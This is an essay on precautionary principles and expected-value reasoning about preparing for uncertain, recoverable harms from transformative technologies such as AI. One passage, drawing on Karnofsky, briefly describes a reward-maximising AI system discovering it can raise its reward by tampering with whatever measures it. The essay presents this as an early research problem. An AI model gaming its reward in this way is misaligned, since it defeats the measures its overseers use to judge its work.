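# Whether uncertain risks short of catastrophe justify early preparation for transformative technology

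## What the question is and the terms it uses

Governments, companies and funders often have to decide whether to prepare for a technology's possible harms before anyone can show that those harms are coming. Antibiotics in animal feed are one such case. Farmers gave livestock small doses to speed their growth, and from about 1965 there was reason to think that the practice bred resistant bacteria, which could leave doctors with fewer drugs that worked on people. Nobody could say how likely that was. The European Union banned some of these growth promoters in 1999. David Gee, in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, calls the ban "belated but still precautionary".

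In those 34 years a government could also warn farmers and doctors, pay for research on how resistance spreads, or set up laboratories to track it, all without banning anything. The general question is whether a credible chance of serious harm within a generation justifies such steps when nobody can show that the harm is likely and few people expect a catastrophe. The question is hardest to answer for transformative technologies, because there is very little past experience of such changes to reason from. A transformative technology is one whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution (adapted from the definition of transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Karnofsky (2016) wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy).

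### Two senses of "non-catastrophic"

A risk can fall short of catastrophe because society could recover from the harm. Mass job loss, a wave of cyberattacks or a global recession could be harms of this kind, even though each would hurt a great many people. The philosopher Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, calls such harms "endurable", a term that also covers a world war fought with conventional weapons. Bostrom adds that an endurable harm need not be acceptable.

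A risk can also count as non-catastrophic because catastrophe is possible but not expected. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion would start a runaway chain reaction and "ignite" the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a real risk at the time, on the grounds that people can only act on the best estimate they have when they decide.

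An argument that works for one of these can fail for the other. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue against ever running a small risk of ruin, because a society that keeps taking such risks will eventually be ruined. If an activity carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending everything each time someone does it, the chance of surviving *n* rounds is 0.9999 to the power *n*. The chance of ruin is about 63% after 10,000 rounds and over 99% after 50,000. The argument depends on ruin preventing any further rounds. If the risk is of a recession instead, the same odds produce an average of one recession per 10,000 rounds, and the gains from the other 9,999 may well outweigh it.

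Bostrom points out that societies got better at handling car crashes, epidemics and industrial accidents by suffering them and then changing their habits. When a harm is recoverable, this is at least a possible reason to wait, since people can study the first cases and then respond. Trial and error can't work for a catastrophe such as the atmosphere igniting, because nobody would survive to learn from it.

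Writers also differ on what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's category of existential risk covers extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Taleb and colleagues apply their strict precautionary rule only to harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria from farms would be a serious harm but probably not a catastrophe by either standard.

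### What it means not to know

Decision theorists sort situations by how much the person choosing knows. In the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, a choice under *risk* is one where we know the possible outcomes and can assign each a probability. Under *uncertainty* we know the outcomes but have no probabilities, or only partial and imprecise ones. Under *ignorance* we do not even have the full list of outcomes. (Ordinary speech uses "risk" for all three, and so does the phrase "credible risk".)

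Gee's examples illustrate these terms. Antibiotics in animal feed were a case of uncertainty, because people knew what might go wrong but had no good figure for how likely it was. The hole in the ozone layer was a case of ignorance until 1974, because before then nobody had considered that CFCs, the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, might cause it. Asbestos involved both risk and ignorance. The danger of breathing the dust was a known risk by 1930, but mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos also causes, was unforeseen until 1959. Forecasts about transformative technologies mostly belong under uncertainty, probably with a good deal of ignorance mixed in.

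Where probabilities are available, the standard tool is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a new technology has a 5% chance of costing a country's workers $100 billion in lost wages and a 95% chance of costing them nothing. The expected loss is 0.05 × $100 billion + 0.95 × $0, or $5 billion. A retraining system that would halve the loss is then worth up to $2.5 billion, even though the country will most likely never need it.

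Without the 5% probability, the calculation can't be done. Some theorists then use rules that don't require probabilities, such as maximin and minimax regret. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest.

Even when their probabilities are unknown, credible risks differ from merely imaginable ones because some evidence or a plausible mechanism supports them. The European Union's Court of First Instance had to draw a rough line between the two when Pfizer, which made one of the banned feed antibiotics, challenged the ban. The court upheld the ban in 2002. According to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on its case law, the court did not require "conclusive scientific evidence" of the danger, but it would not accept a measure based on a "purely hypothetical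 approach to the risk". Officials had to assess the danger before acting, even if their assessment was incomplete.

The philosopher David Resnik offers a similar test, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for the hypothesis behind it, for example that it coheres with what we already know or resembles something that has happened before. Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability, so one can find a threat plausible and still think it almost impossible that it will happen. The 1945 fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere arguably counts as plausible, since physicists could state and check the mechanism.

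### Rio, Wingspread and the parts of a precautionary principle

Diplomats and campaigners have tried to turn the idea of acting before proof into a rule, the precautionary principle. It has many versions, and the most quoted is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", it bars states from citing a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

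In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation, and agreed on a stronger text, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They wrote that "precautionary measures should be taken" whenever an activity threatens people's health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. They added that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes the activity, not on the public.

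Principle 15 and the Wingspread statement differ in what they require. Principle 15 rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Turner and Hartzell observe in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) that someone who takes no precautions still complies with it, provided they do not give scientific uncertainty as the reason. The Wingspread participants asked for action, dropped both the word "serious" and the condition that measures be cost-effective, and moved the burden of proof. But Turner and Hartzell point out that the phrase "should be taken" in the statement does not specify who must take the measures or who pays for them.

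To compare versions like these, the philosopher Neil Manson proposed in 2002 that every precautionary principle has the same three parts. A *damage condition* specifies the kind of harm that counts. A *knowledge condition* specifies how much we must know about the link between the activity and the harm. A *remedy* specifies what to do when a case meets both conditions. Fill in the blanks differently and you get a different principle:

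| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, Rio | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on that ground |
| Science and Environmental Health Network, Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects still unproven | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
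| Resnik | Serious threats | Plausibility | Reasonable measures to prevent or reduce the harm |
| Taleb and colleagues | Irreversible, system-wide ruin | Suspicion of harm, without near-certainty of safety | No go-ahead for the activity |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Whatever would avert it |

Manson constructed the last of these in order to refute it. His objection is an old one, also made against Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. There might instead be a god who punishes people for believing on those grounds. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe, for instance by blocking the one technology that would have prevented some other disaster. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough reason to act, it is as much a reason to avoid the precaution as to avoid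 the original danger, so the rule cannot guide anyone.

So the knowledge condition has to require more than a possibility of harm. But Turner and Hartzell warn that if it requires too much evidence, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was written for. They doubt that anyone can state the threshold precisely without making the principle implausible. The damage condition also raises a problem when the technology is not a chemical or a crop, because the Rio and Wingspread wordings both concern health and the environment. Anyone who wants to apply them to mass job loss has to argue for the extension.

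### Preparation and restriction

Manson's remedies range from funding research to stopping the activity altogether, and treating them as one thing causes a good deal of confusion. *Restriction* limits the development, release or use of a technology. *Preparation* gets people ready for a technology's effects without limiting the technology, before anyone has shown that the harm is coming. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four responses to a risky activity: abstaining from it, making the harm less likely, reducing the damage while the activity continues, and setting up a system in advance to repair the damage. Abstaining is clearly restriction, and setting up a repair system is clearly preparation. The middle two can be either, depending on whether they limit what people may do with the technology.

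The three kinds of preparation are informing the public, funding research, and building the means to respond. Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), milder responses such as funding a research programme or informing people about a product's possible adverse effects can be applications of the principle in their own right. The Commission also accepts that a total ban will sometimes be disproportionate to a potential risk, and that doing nothing can be a legitimate response.

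If the measures differ this much in how burdensome they are, it would be odd to require the same evidence for all of them. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill made this point in 1965, in a passage that Gee quotes. He wrote that we might restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight evidence", because little harm follows if we are wrong. Replacing a workplace oil that might cause cancer takes fair evidence, and making people give up smoking, or the fats and sugar they like, takes very strong evidence. All three examples limit what people may use, but the reasoning extends to less burdensome measures that limit nothing.

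Gee attaches rough percentages to standards of evidence already in use. Proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal court is at 90–99%, the "scientific suspicion of risk" that was enough for precautionary action under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law is at 10–33%, and household fire insurance is at 1–10%. The figures are illustrative, but the insurance example is useful because buying insurance is a way to prepare for a fire without giving up activities that could cause one, such as cooking.

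Preparation that is expensive or hard to reverse may need more than minimal evidence to justify it. Most research seems to need almost none, because funders can stop it when the money would be better spent elsewhere. A public warning costs little to issue, but nobody can take it back, and a false alarm may make people less likely to believe the next one. Building the means to respond, such as a retraining system for millions of workers or spare hospital capacity, can be expensive for decades. It can also lead to restriction, since a regulator set up to watch a technology may later acquire the power to limit it.

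There are four broad positions on these choices. Some people, including Karnofsky, weigh the stakes by their probability and consider preparation worthwhile whenever its expected benefit exceeds its cost, even if the harm will probably never come. Defenders of precaution in the Wingspread tradition hold that a plausible threat of serious harm is reason enough to act before there is proof, even if society could recover from the harm. Taleb and colleagues would let precaution override everything else only where irreversible ruin is possible, and would weigh costs and benefits as usual for recoverable harms. Others would wait for evidence before acting against any particular harm, and meanwhile build up the government's capacity to regulate and society's resilience (its capacity to withstand a harm, limit its spread and recover, whatever the source).

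## The expected-value case for preparing on a credible chance

Expected value gives the most direct argument for preparing early. If a harm has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, a measure that removes a fraction *r* of that loss saves *p* × *r* × *L* on average. The measure is worth taking when this saving is greater than its cost, *C*, which happens when *p* is above the break-even probability, *C* / (*r* × *L*).

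Suppose a new technology has a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss over the next generation, perhaps through mass unemployment, and early preparation would avoid a tenth of the damage. Preparation would then save $100 billion if the harm came. A 10% chance of saving $100 billion is worth $10 billion, so a government could justify spending up to that much. If the programme costs only $2 billion, the break-even probability is $2 billion / $100 billion, or 2%. A minister who is 95% sure that the harm will never happen should still pay for it. (These sums leave out discounting. If the loss is 20 years away and the government discounts at 3% a year, the ceiling drops from $10 billion to about $5.5 billion, and the break-even probability rises to about 3.6%.)

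This argument doesn't depend on extinction or on people who haven't been born yet. A $1 trillion loss is a serious harm from which a country or the world could recover. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about much larger harms, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. From published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they calculate a risk of at least 17% over the next century. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such an event in the next decade. They argue that this would justify much more spending on prevention even if future generations did not matter. Their argument doesn't require accurate estimates because, as with the break-even idea, "it often suffices that the risks exceed some low value".

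The amount worth spending is far larger when the possible loss is extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who would give up at least 70% of everyone's consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. By comparison, removing a 10% risk of a $1 trillion loss is worth a one-time payment of $100 billion. Modest programmes against recoverable harms can be justified without arguments about extinction, though people sometimes use those arguments to defend them.

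It is harder to explain why a government should follow the average when its programme will probably turn out to be unnecessary. At a 10% risk, nine in ten governments that paid the $2 billion would get nothing for it. Tomasik (2014), in *Why Maximize Expected Value?*, compares saving one kitten for certain with a 50% chance of saving three, and gives two reasons for taking the gamble. First, the choice that helps the most individuals on average sometimes also gives each individual the best chance of help. If the one kitten is picked at random from the three, each has a one in three chance of being saved under the safe option and a one in two chance under the gamble. Second, a long series of good bets tends to produce a net gain. If a government spent $40 billion on 20 of these programmes, against 20 independent risks, there is an 88% chance that at least one programme would be needed and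 save it $100 billion.

The argument that bets average out over many rounds is weaker for a transformative technology taken alone, since there may be only one such transition in a lifetime. But a government faces many other risks, so it can still expect its bets to average out to some extent.

### What it is worth to know first

The same arithmetic can justify research but not restriction. Suppose a harm of 100 has a 5% probability, and a restriction would prevent it entirely but impose a loss of 10 whatever happens. Doing nothing has an expected loss of only 5, so a government that has to decide without further information should leave the technology alone.

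Now suppose it could learn whether the harm is coming before choosing. In 5% of cases the harm is coming, and it would pay 10 to prevent it. In the other 95% it would pay nothing. Its expected cost would be 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, compared with 5 when it chooses without knowing. Finding out is therefore worth up to 4.5, nearly half the cost of the restriction, even though it would be wrong to impose the restriction without finding out.

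The value of knowing varies with the probability:

| Probability of harm | Expected loss with no restriction | Cost of restricting blindly | Expected cost if the truth comes first | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Research is most valuable at the break-even probability of 10%, where restricting and not restricting have the same expected value. At 90%, the government should restrict even without research, which would only occasionally prevent an unnecessary restriction.

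Real research never settles a question this completely. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017), which applies these methods to global catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war, therefore treats the value of perfect information as an upper limit on research spending. Imperfect information can still be worth a lot. Suppose a study would detect the harm in 80% of the cases where it is coming and raise a false alarm in 10% of the cases where it isn't. After an alarm, the chance of harm rises from 5% to about 30%, well above the break-even point of 10%, so the government restricts. Its expected cost, including false alarms and missed harms, is 2.35, so the study is worth 2.65.

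A weaker study might be worth nothing. If it detected 60% of real harms and gave false alarms 40% of the time, an alarm would raise the probability of harm only to about 7%. The government would not restrict the technology whatever the result, so it would have no reason to pay for the study. Barrett likewise finds that research generally has the most value when it has a good chance of informing a choice between options. The study also has to finish while there is still time to restrict the technology.

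The 10 in this example stands for whatever people lose when they can't use the technology. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) offers a way to estimate this loss by comparing the harm from misuse with the value of legitimate use, then asking how much of each a restriction would remove. If misuse does a fifth as much harm as legitimate use does good, a rule that stops half the misuse and a fifth of the legitimate use does twice as much harm as it prevents. Research on misuse causes no such loss. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) goes further and treats the need to understand AI risks better as a reason to regulate, although this argument can lead to different conclusions about rules on what developers may do and rules on how they do it.

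### Karnofsky's 10%

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much of its effort to put into risks from a technology that did not exist. Karnofsky supplemented the rough definition of transformative AI with a more detailed one, which an AI system can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that goes on to drive a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.
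- It could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of the world's wages, for about what it costs to employ people.
- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

The definition of transformative AI sets a very high bar. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who read the definition imagine something much smaller. On the six measures of human well-being and empowerment that Muehlhauser charted, the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes from the Black Death or the two world wars.

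Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He called this view "moderately robust", meaning he was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would also arrive at 10% or more. He was highly confident only that it would arrive at 1% or more. Decision theorists would call this uncertainty rather than risk, because he gave two lower limits, held with different degrees of confidence, instead of a single probability.

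Some of the evidence came from a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which leading AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2024 (median answer) or 2034 (mean answer). Karnofsky suspected that people had answered such surveys without much thought, and gave more weight to long conversations with three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had been listing the core problems AI still had to solve. The list was not clearly very long, and nothing on it obviously needed decades of trial and error. Karnofsky admitted that the three were friends and not a representative sample, and that outsiders could not check most of the reasoning.

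Karnofsky answered two objections to acting on a figure like this. The first was that AI researchers had made overconfident forecasts before. Karnofsky thought this justified some discount but not an extreme one, because those forecasts came mostly before the mid-1970s. The second was that the argument resembled "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands money by promising an enormous payoff whose probability nobody can show to be zero. Karnofsky agreed that "I can't prove that the probability is very low" is no reason to think it is reasonably high, but saw a difference in that the investigation could have produced a lower number. For instance, Karnofsky put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less.

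In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained why a 10% chance was enough to justify acting. Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, how neglected they were, and whether money could achieve anything. Karnofsky thought the stakes were high enough, compared with any American policy issue the organisation had looked at, to more than make up for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years" discount. Few people were working on the risks. Twenty years counted as urgent for a philanthropist because building up a field of research can take that long. The first commitment was mostly senior staff time, with a formal review after about a year.

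This was an expected-value argument, but Karnofsky did not put numbers on *r* or *L*. The 10% is the chance that the technology arrives, and *p* is that figure multiplied by the chance that the technology then does harm. Suppose transformative AI would have a one in five chance of causing the $1 trillion loss. A 10% chance of the technology then means a 2% chance of the loss, and the $2 billion programme only breaks even. With the 1% figure, the chance of the loss is 0.2%, and the programme is worth at most $200 million. So the 1% figure, in which Karnofsky was highly confident, can justify a small research programme, but a large one needs the less certain 10%.

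The harms that moved Karnofsky were also irrecoverable. Karnofsky expected AI progress to be good on the whole and had the rough impression that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, but thought the possibility mattered a great deal given the stakes. Karnofsky gave job losses lower priority, reasoning that they would probably develop gradually enough for people to respond, would do less extreme damage and were somewhat less neglected. Someone who wants to prepare for mass job loss can use the same method but can't assume the same conclusion, because the loss is smaller and, if it does develop gradually, acting early gains less.

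### Caution without a one-sided rule

The expected-value approach counts a technology's benefits as fully as its harms, so it can seem to conflict with precaution. Tomasik's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* opens with an example of this apparent conflict, in which two new pesticides have each had one preliminary study. Pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, and pesticide B looks less likely to. A regulator who assumes the worst until someone proves otherwise must spend as much on controlling B as on controlling A. Tomasik would instead give A, say, a 0.9 chance of causing cancer and B a 0.4 chance. If everything else is equal, controls on A are then worth 2.25 times as much as controls on B.

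A rule of assuming the worst can also keep a known poison in use. Bleaching paper with chlorine produces dioxin, which the US Environmental Protection Agency described in 1985 as the most potent carcinogen ever tested in laboratory animals. Tomasik imagines that no safe alternative exists and that someone invents a new bleach with different, unstudied by-products. The worst case for those is perhaps as bad as dioxin, so the rule gives no reason to switch, even though the by-products are very probably less harmful. (Tomasik says that the target is the popular "better safe than sorry" version of precaution and may not apply to more careful ones.)

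Tomasik nevertheless favours considerable caution about novel technologies. A new pesticide is similar to those already in use, but we have no experience with anything like molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. If it works, people could have the benefits for billions of years, so "there's no hurry". If it goes wrong, the damage could last indefinitely in the worst cases. A short delay gives up a tiny part of the benefit and may avoid a permanent loss.

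The argument for delaying a technology is strong when the danger is a catastrophe and much weaker when society could recover from the harm. Suppose a technology would bring $100 billion a year for 1,000 years, without discounting, and a government considers delaying it by one year for safety work. The delay costs $100 billion. If the danger is losing the whole $100 trillion permanently, the delay has to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points to break even. If the danger is a one-off loss of $1 trillion, it has to lower the risk by 10 percentage points.

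Delay is also a form of restriction, and Tomasik thinks it has limits even where the danger is permanent. People who hold back may lose ground to others with fewer scruples, so they may need to keep developing safety measures of their own. Tomasik would prefer that countries agree on controls, as they do for arms, rather than have the cautious ones join a race. Research and planning avoid this difficulty because people can do both without slowing the technology down.

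### Preparation that costs little if nothing happens

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue for preparing early because much of the preparation is "low-cost when it is not needed", and because it may be too late if decision-makers wait until they are certain. They define an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI takes over much of the work of research and drives perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade. They think one is more likely than not this century, and possible within ten years, but accept that AI could turn out to be only as important as the personal computer. In that case, society would have lost little by preparing.

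Some of their proposals would be useful even without an intelligence explosion, such as giving civil servants who work on sensitive matters access to the AI tools that the public already uses, and paying AI experts enough to recruit them into government. Other proposals would take effect only under stated conditions. For example, a country might agree now on safeguards that apply once AI systems show a particular dangerous ability, and until then pay only to design and run tests for it.

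A government can lower the break-even probability by planning now and paying for the full response only if a warning comes. Suppose a $20 billion response would avoid a tenth of the $1 trillion loss. If the government pays for the whole response today, the harm must be at least 20% likely for it to break even. If it spends $100 million on a plan and a warning system, and pays the $20 billion only after a warning, the break-even probability falls to about 0.13%, assuming the system is never wrong. If the system also gives a false alarm in one out of every 20 cases where no harm is coming, the break-even probability is about 1.4%. This approach requires a warning early enough for the response to work, which would not be possible for a response that takes ten years to build.

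The insurance comparison is inexact. An insurer knows roughly how often houses burn down and is bound by contract to pay, whereas people who prepare for an intelligence explosion have no record of past cases and no guarantee that their plans will help. MacAskill and Moorhouse are also mostly concerned with graver harms, which come from decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as who ends up holding power. But the point about conditional costs also applies to recoverable harms. A government could pass a law today that extends unemployment benefits only when unemployment rises above some level, and it would pay almost nothing until then.

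### Whether early work achieves anything

All these calculations assume that *r* is above zero. It is probably the least certain number in the formula, and the result is proportional to it. If preparation avoids a thousandth of the $1 trillion loss instead of a tenth, the $10 billion ceiling falls to $100 million.

For years Karnofsky had thought that early technical work was very unlikely to be relevant, because the methods behind transformative AI would be so different by the time it arrived. In 2016 he still conceded that such work "could easily be futile". MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example where waiting is better. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, paying people to search for drug candidates by hand has limited value, since whatever they find will matter only until the AI arrives.

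One reply is that some research problems are already concrete enough to work on. Karnofsky's example is a system that learns by maximising a numerical reward, as DeepMind's system did when it learned to play Atari games from the score. A more capable system of this kind might discover that it can get the highest reward by tampering with whatever measures the reward. Researchers could study that flaw in 2016 without knowing what later systems would look like. Even if their solutions proved useless, the field would have more people who understood the problem.

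Another reply is that some things can only be done early. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that new institutions and treaties take years to negotiate and officials take years to train. Rivals may also agree to share power while neither knows who will come out ahead, but refuse once one of them is ahead. These are reasons to expect *r* to fall the longer one waits. They also apply to recoverable harms when preparation takes a long time, as it does when setting up a training system for a new kind of work.

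Economic models can show how much early work might matter if it succeeds. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger AI and safety research. Moving some computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic scenario and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. Early research helps more because the knowledge it produces reduces every later danger. But Gan assumes that safety research works, so these results are not evidence that it does. The best evidence about *r* would probably come from funding small projects and seeing what they produce, so such projects would also be valuable for the information they provide.

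### Side effects

The formula leaves out any harm that preparation itself might do, and such harm can easily reverse the result. The $2 billion programme has an expected benefit of $10 billion. If it also has a 5% chance of causing a public panic that leads to a bad law costing $200 billion, the expected damage is also $10 billion, and the programme is no longer worth its cost.

Karnofsky was particularly worried about the effects of drawing attention to AI risks. He thought it had already contributed to exaggerated media coverage, which could lead to premature regulation. Regulation might slow down useful systems that posed few risks, drive research underground or abroad, or turn AI researchers against the subject of AI risk. Anyone with a grant to study misuse would also have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible.

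Karnofsky replied that the attention already existed, so premature regulation was a risk whatever Open Philanthropy did. Funding careful public analysis might then reduce that risk, even if the analysts only argued against regulation. This is plausible, but it applies only to a funder who arrives after the publicity, not to whoever first raises the alarm.

Safety research can also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by committing to a fixed plan for safety work before knowing how well the work will go, unless the work also makes AI more capable. This risk seems smaller for a recoverable harm such as job loss, because a study of which workers are likely to lose their jobs does little to help anyone replace them.

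### Other uses for the money

Passing the break-even test means only that a measure is better than doing nothing. At a 10% chance of harm, the $2 billion programme returns $5 for every dollar spent. If a vaccination campaign would return $8, the money should go there first. The programme would match that return only if the chance of harm were 16%, rather than the 2% needed to break even.

Karnofsky cared about neglect because when hardly anyone works on a problem, the best projects are probably still unfunded, and an extra dollar may do an unusual amount of good. He thought this was true of AI risk in 2016 but saw that it might change, since well-funded laboratories could end up doing all the relevant work. There were also few projects ready to fund, which is partly why the first commitment was staff time.

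Each part of a large programme should pass the test, because the programme as a whole can pass even when some of the spending is wasteful. Spending $10 billion to avoid a tenth of the $1 trillion loss just breaks even. But the first $2 billion might avoid 8% of the loss and the remaining $8 billion only another 2%. The last $8 billion would then have an expected benefit of $2 billion, so the government should stop after the first $2 billion.

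The value of each programme also depends on what else society is doing. An American Economic Association summary of research on preventing several disasters gives the example of a society considering a defence against asteroids when a separate project ends the threat of catastrophic climate change. Because society is now safer overall, it should be willing to accept more risk elsewhere, so the asteroid defence is worth less even though the asteroid risk is unchanged. This effect is probably small for recoverable harms, because removing one of them changes overall safety much less. More ordinary overlaps still matter, however. For example, if better unemployment benefits already cover half of what workers would lose, a retraining scheme can save at most the other half.

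## The case for precaution against serious harm

The break-even test needs at least a rough probability. Many defenders of precaution think that we often have no usable figure for a new technology, and that a plausible threat of serious harm is still reason enough to act. They apply this reasoning to harms from which society could recover, which most of the arguments below concern.

Some reasons for precaution are moral. Suppose a technology would make its owners $2 trillion richer and cost other people $1 trillion in lost wages. The total is positive, but the people who lose wages did not choose the risk and may never share in the gain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them or whether people took the risk willingly.

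Another reason for precaution is political. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes the typical situation that calls for precaution as a trade-off between a short-term gain, often for someone influential, and a harm that is uncertain or far away. People who stand to gain now have more reason to lobby than people who might be hurt in 20 years, so governments will probably act too late more often than too early. A rule that favours acting would correct this bias, provided the history of regulation shows that it exists.

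### Resnik's reasonable measures

David Resnik argues that we should take reasonable measures against threats that are both plausible and serious. In *The precautionary principle and medical decision making* (2004), he applies this principle to decisions by doctors and patients who lack evidence about how a treatment will turn out. Hardly any of these decisions could lead to a catastrophe for society, so the principle also covers more ordinary harms.

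A threat's seriousness depends on how much harm it could do and whether the damage is reversible. A reversible harm can therefore be serious if it is large enough. When judging whether a threat is plausible, Resnik also favours hypotheses that are simple and precise and explain a lot.

What precaution requires depends largely on which measures count as "reasonable". Resnik's criteria are that a measure should be effective, proportionate to the threat, realistic about it, cost-effective, and consistent with how we treat similar threats. If a health ministry feared a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals, keeping offline copies of patient records would meet all of these criteria. Taking every hospital off the internet would also stop many attacks but would be disproportionate. Sending staff a reminder to be careful would be cheap but probably ineffective. To be consistent, a ministry that pays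 for copies to protect against attacks should also pay for them where floods are an equal danger.

Resnik does not consider the list complete, and gives no formula for judging a measure that does well on one criterion and badly on another. The lack of a formula is partly deliberate. Besides uncertainty about the facts, Resnik recognises uncertainty about values, such as how many dollars a lost species is worth. A formula would have to settle that question, but people who apply the criteria case by case can sometimes agree on a measure without settling it. The drawback is that two sensible officials can apply the same criteria and disagree.

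### The charge that precaution forbids everything

The best-known objection to precaution is that it rules out every option, including doing nothing. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein makes this objection to a strong version of the principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible danger to people or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulation nearly always creates some risk of its own, so the same principle also forbids it.

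One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save anywhere from five lives a year to more than a hundred. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close some local water companies and lead their customers to dig wells with even more arsenic. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Long testing of new medicines protects people from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from patients who need them.

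Sunstein thinks people overlook the harm that precautions can cause because they look at one danger at a time. They also mind losses more than missed gains, and tend to assume that nature is safer than technology. They therefore notice a patient harmed by a new drug more than a patient who dies waiting for it.

The objection does not apply to weak versions such as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which Sunstein calls sensible. These versions are close to truisms, but some people reject them. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take any costly step on global warming until we are sure it is a problem. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* (Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu, 2019) likewise argues that weak versions may be useful even if they are philosophically empty, because opponents of rules on lead, asbestos and cigarette smoke exploited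 scientific uncertainty to delay those rules.

Sunstein would also match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify informing the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. Research and informing the public are both forms of preparation, so Sunstein objects mainly to restriction.

Defenders of stronger versions of the precautionary principle often reply that it applies only to serious threats with some evidence behind them. This excludes trivial risks, but Steel points out that a precaution can have side effects that are just as serious and backed by as much evidence. Restricting the principle to catastrophes doesn't solve the problem either. Koplin and colleagues give the example of sharp cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, which might conceivably destabilise countries and make nuclear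 war more likely.

Steel's own answer is a more exact idea of proportionality, with two parts:

- *Consistency*: the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- *Efficiency*: among the precautions that pass the consistency test, we should prefer the less costly.

We test for consistency by applying the rule to the precaution itself. Suppose the rule is that a country should stop using any energy source if there is scientific evidence that it could kill thousands of people. The rule counts against both nuclear power and the coal plants that would replace it. A nuclear ban that leads to more coal use fails the test, while stronger containment buildings around the reactors would pass. In the arsenic case, a tighter limit might fail by itself but pass if the government also helped small water companies pay for it.

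Steel also proposes a way to choose the rule. We first decide what level of safety we want and count any failure to reach it as the harm. We then look for the lowest standard of evidence that does not also rule out the precaution. If no version of the rule can consistently recommend an action, the principle cannot justify it. Steel suggests that the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, as a preemptive war, might fail this test.

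I think this answers Sunstein's charge, since a rule that has passed the consistency test cannot forbid the measure it recommends. The answer works especially well for preparation, because studying a danger or keeping spare equipment can waste money but rarely threatens a harm as bad as the one it guards against.

Koplin and colleagues also argue that if we avoid contradictions by allowing only the precautions that pass a cost-benefit analysis, we could do the analysis without the principle. Unlike cost-benefit analysis, Steel's proportionality needs no probabilities and compares the cost of one precaution only with the cost of another. It can therefore recommend measures that are not worth their expected cost.

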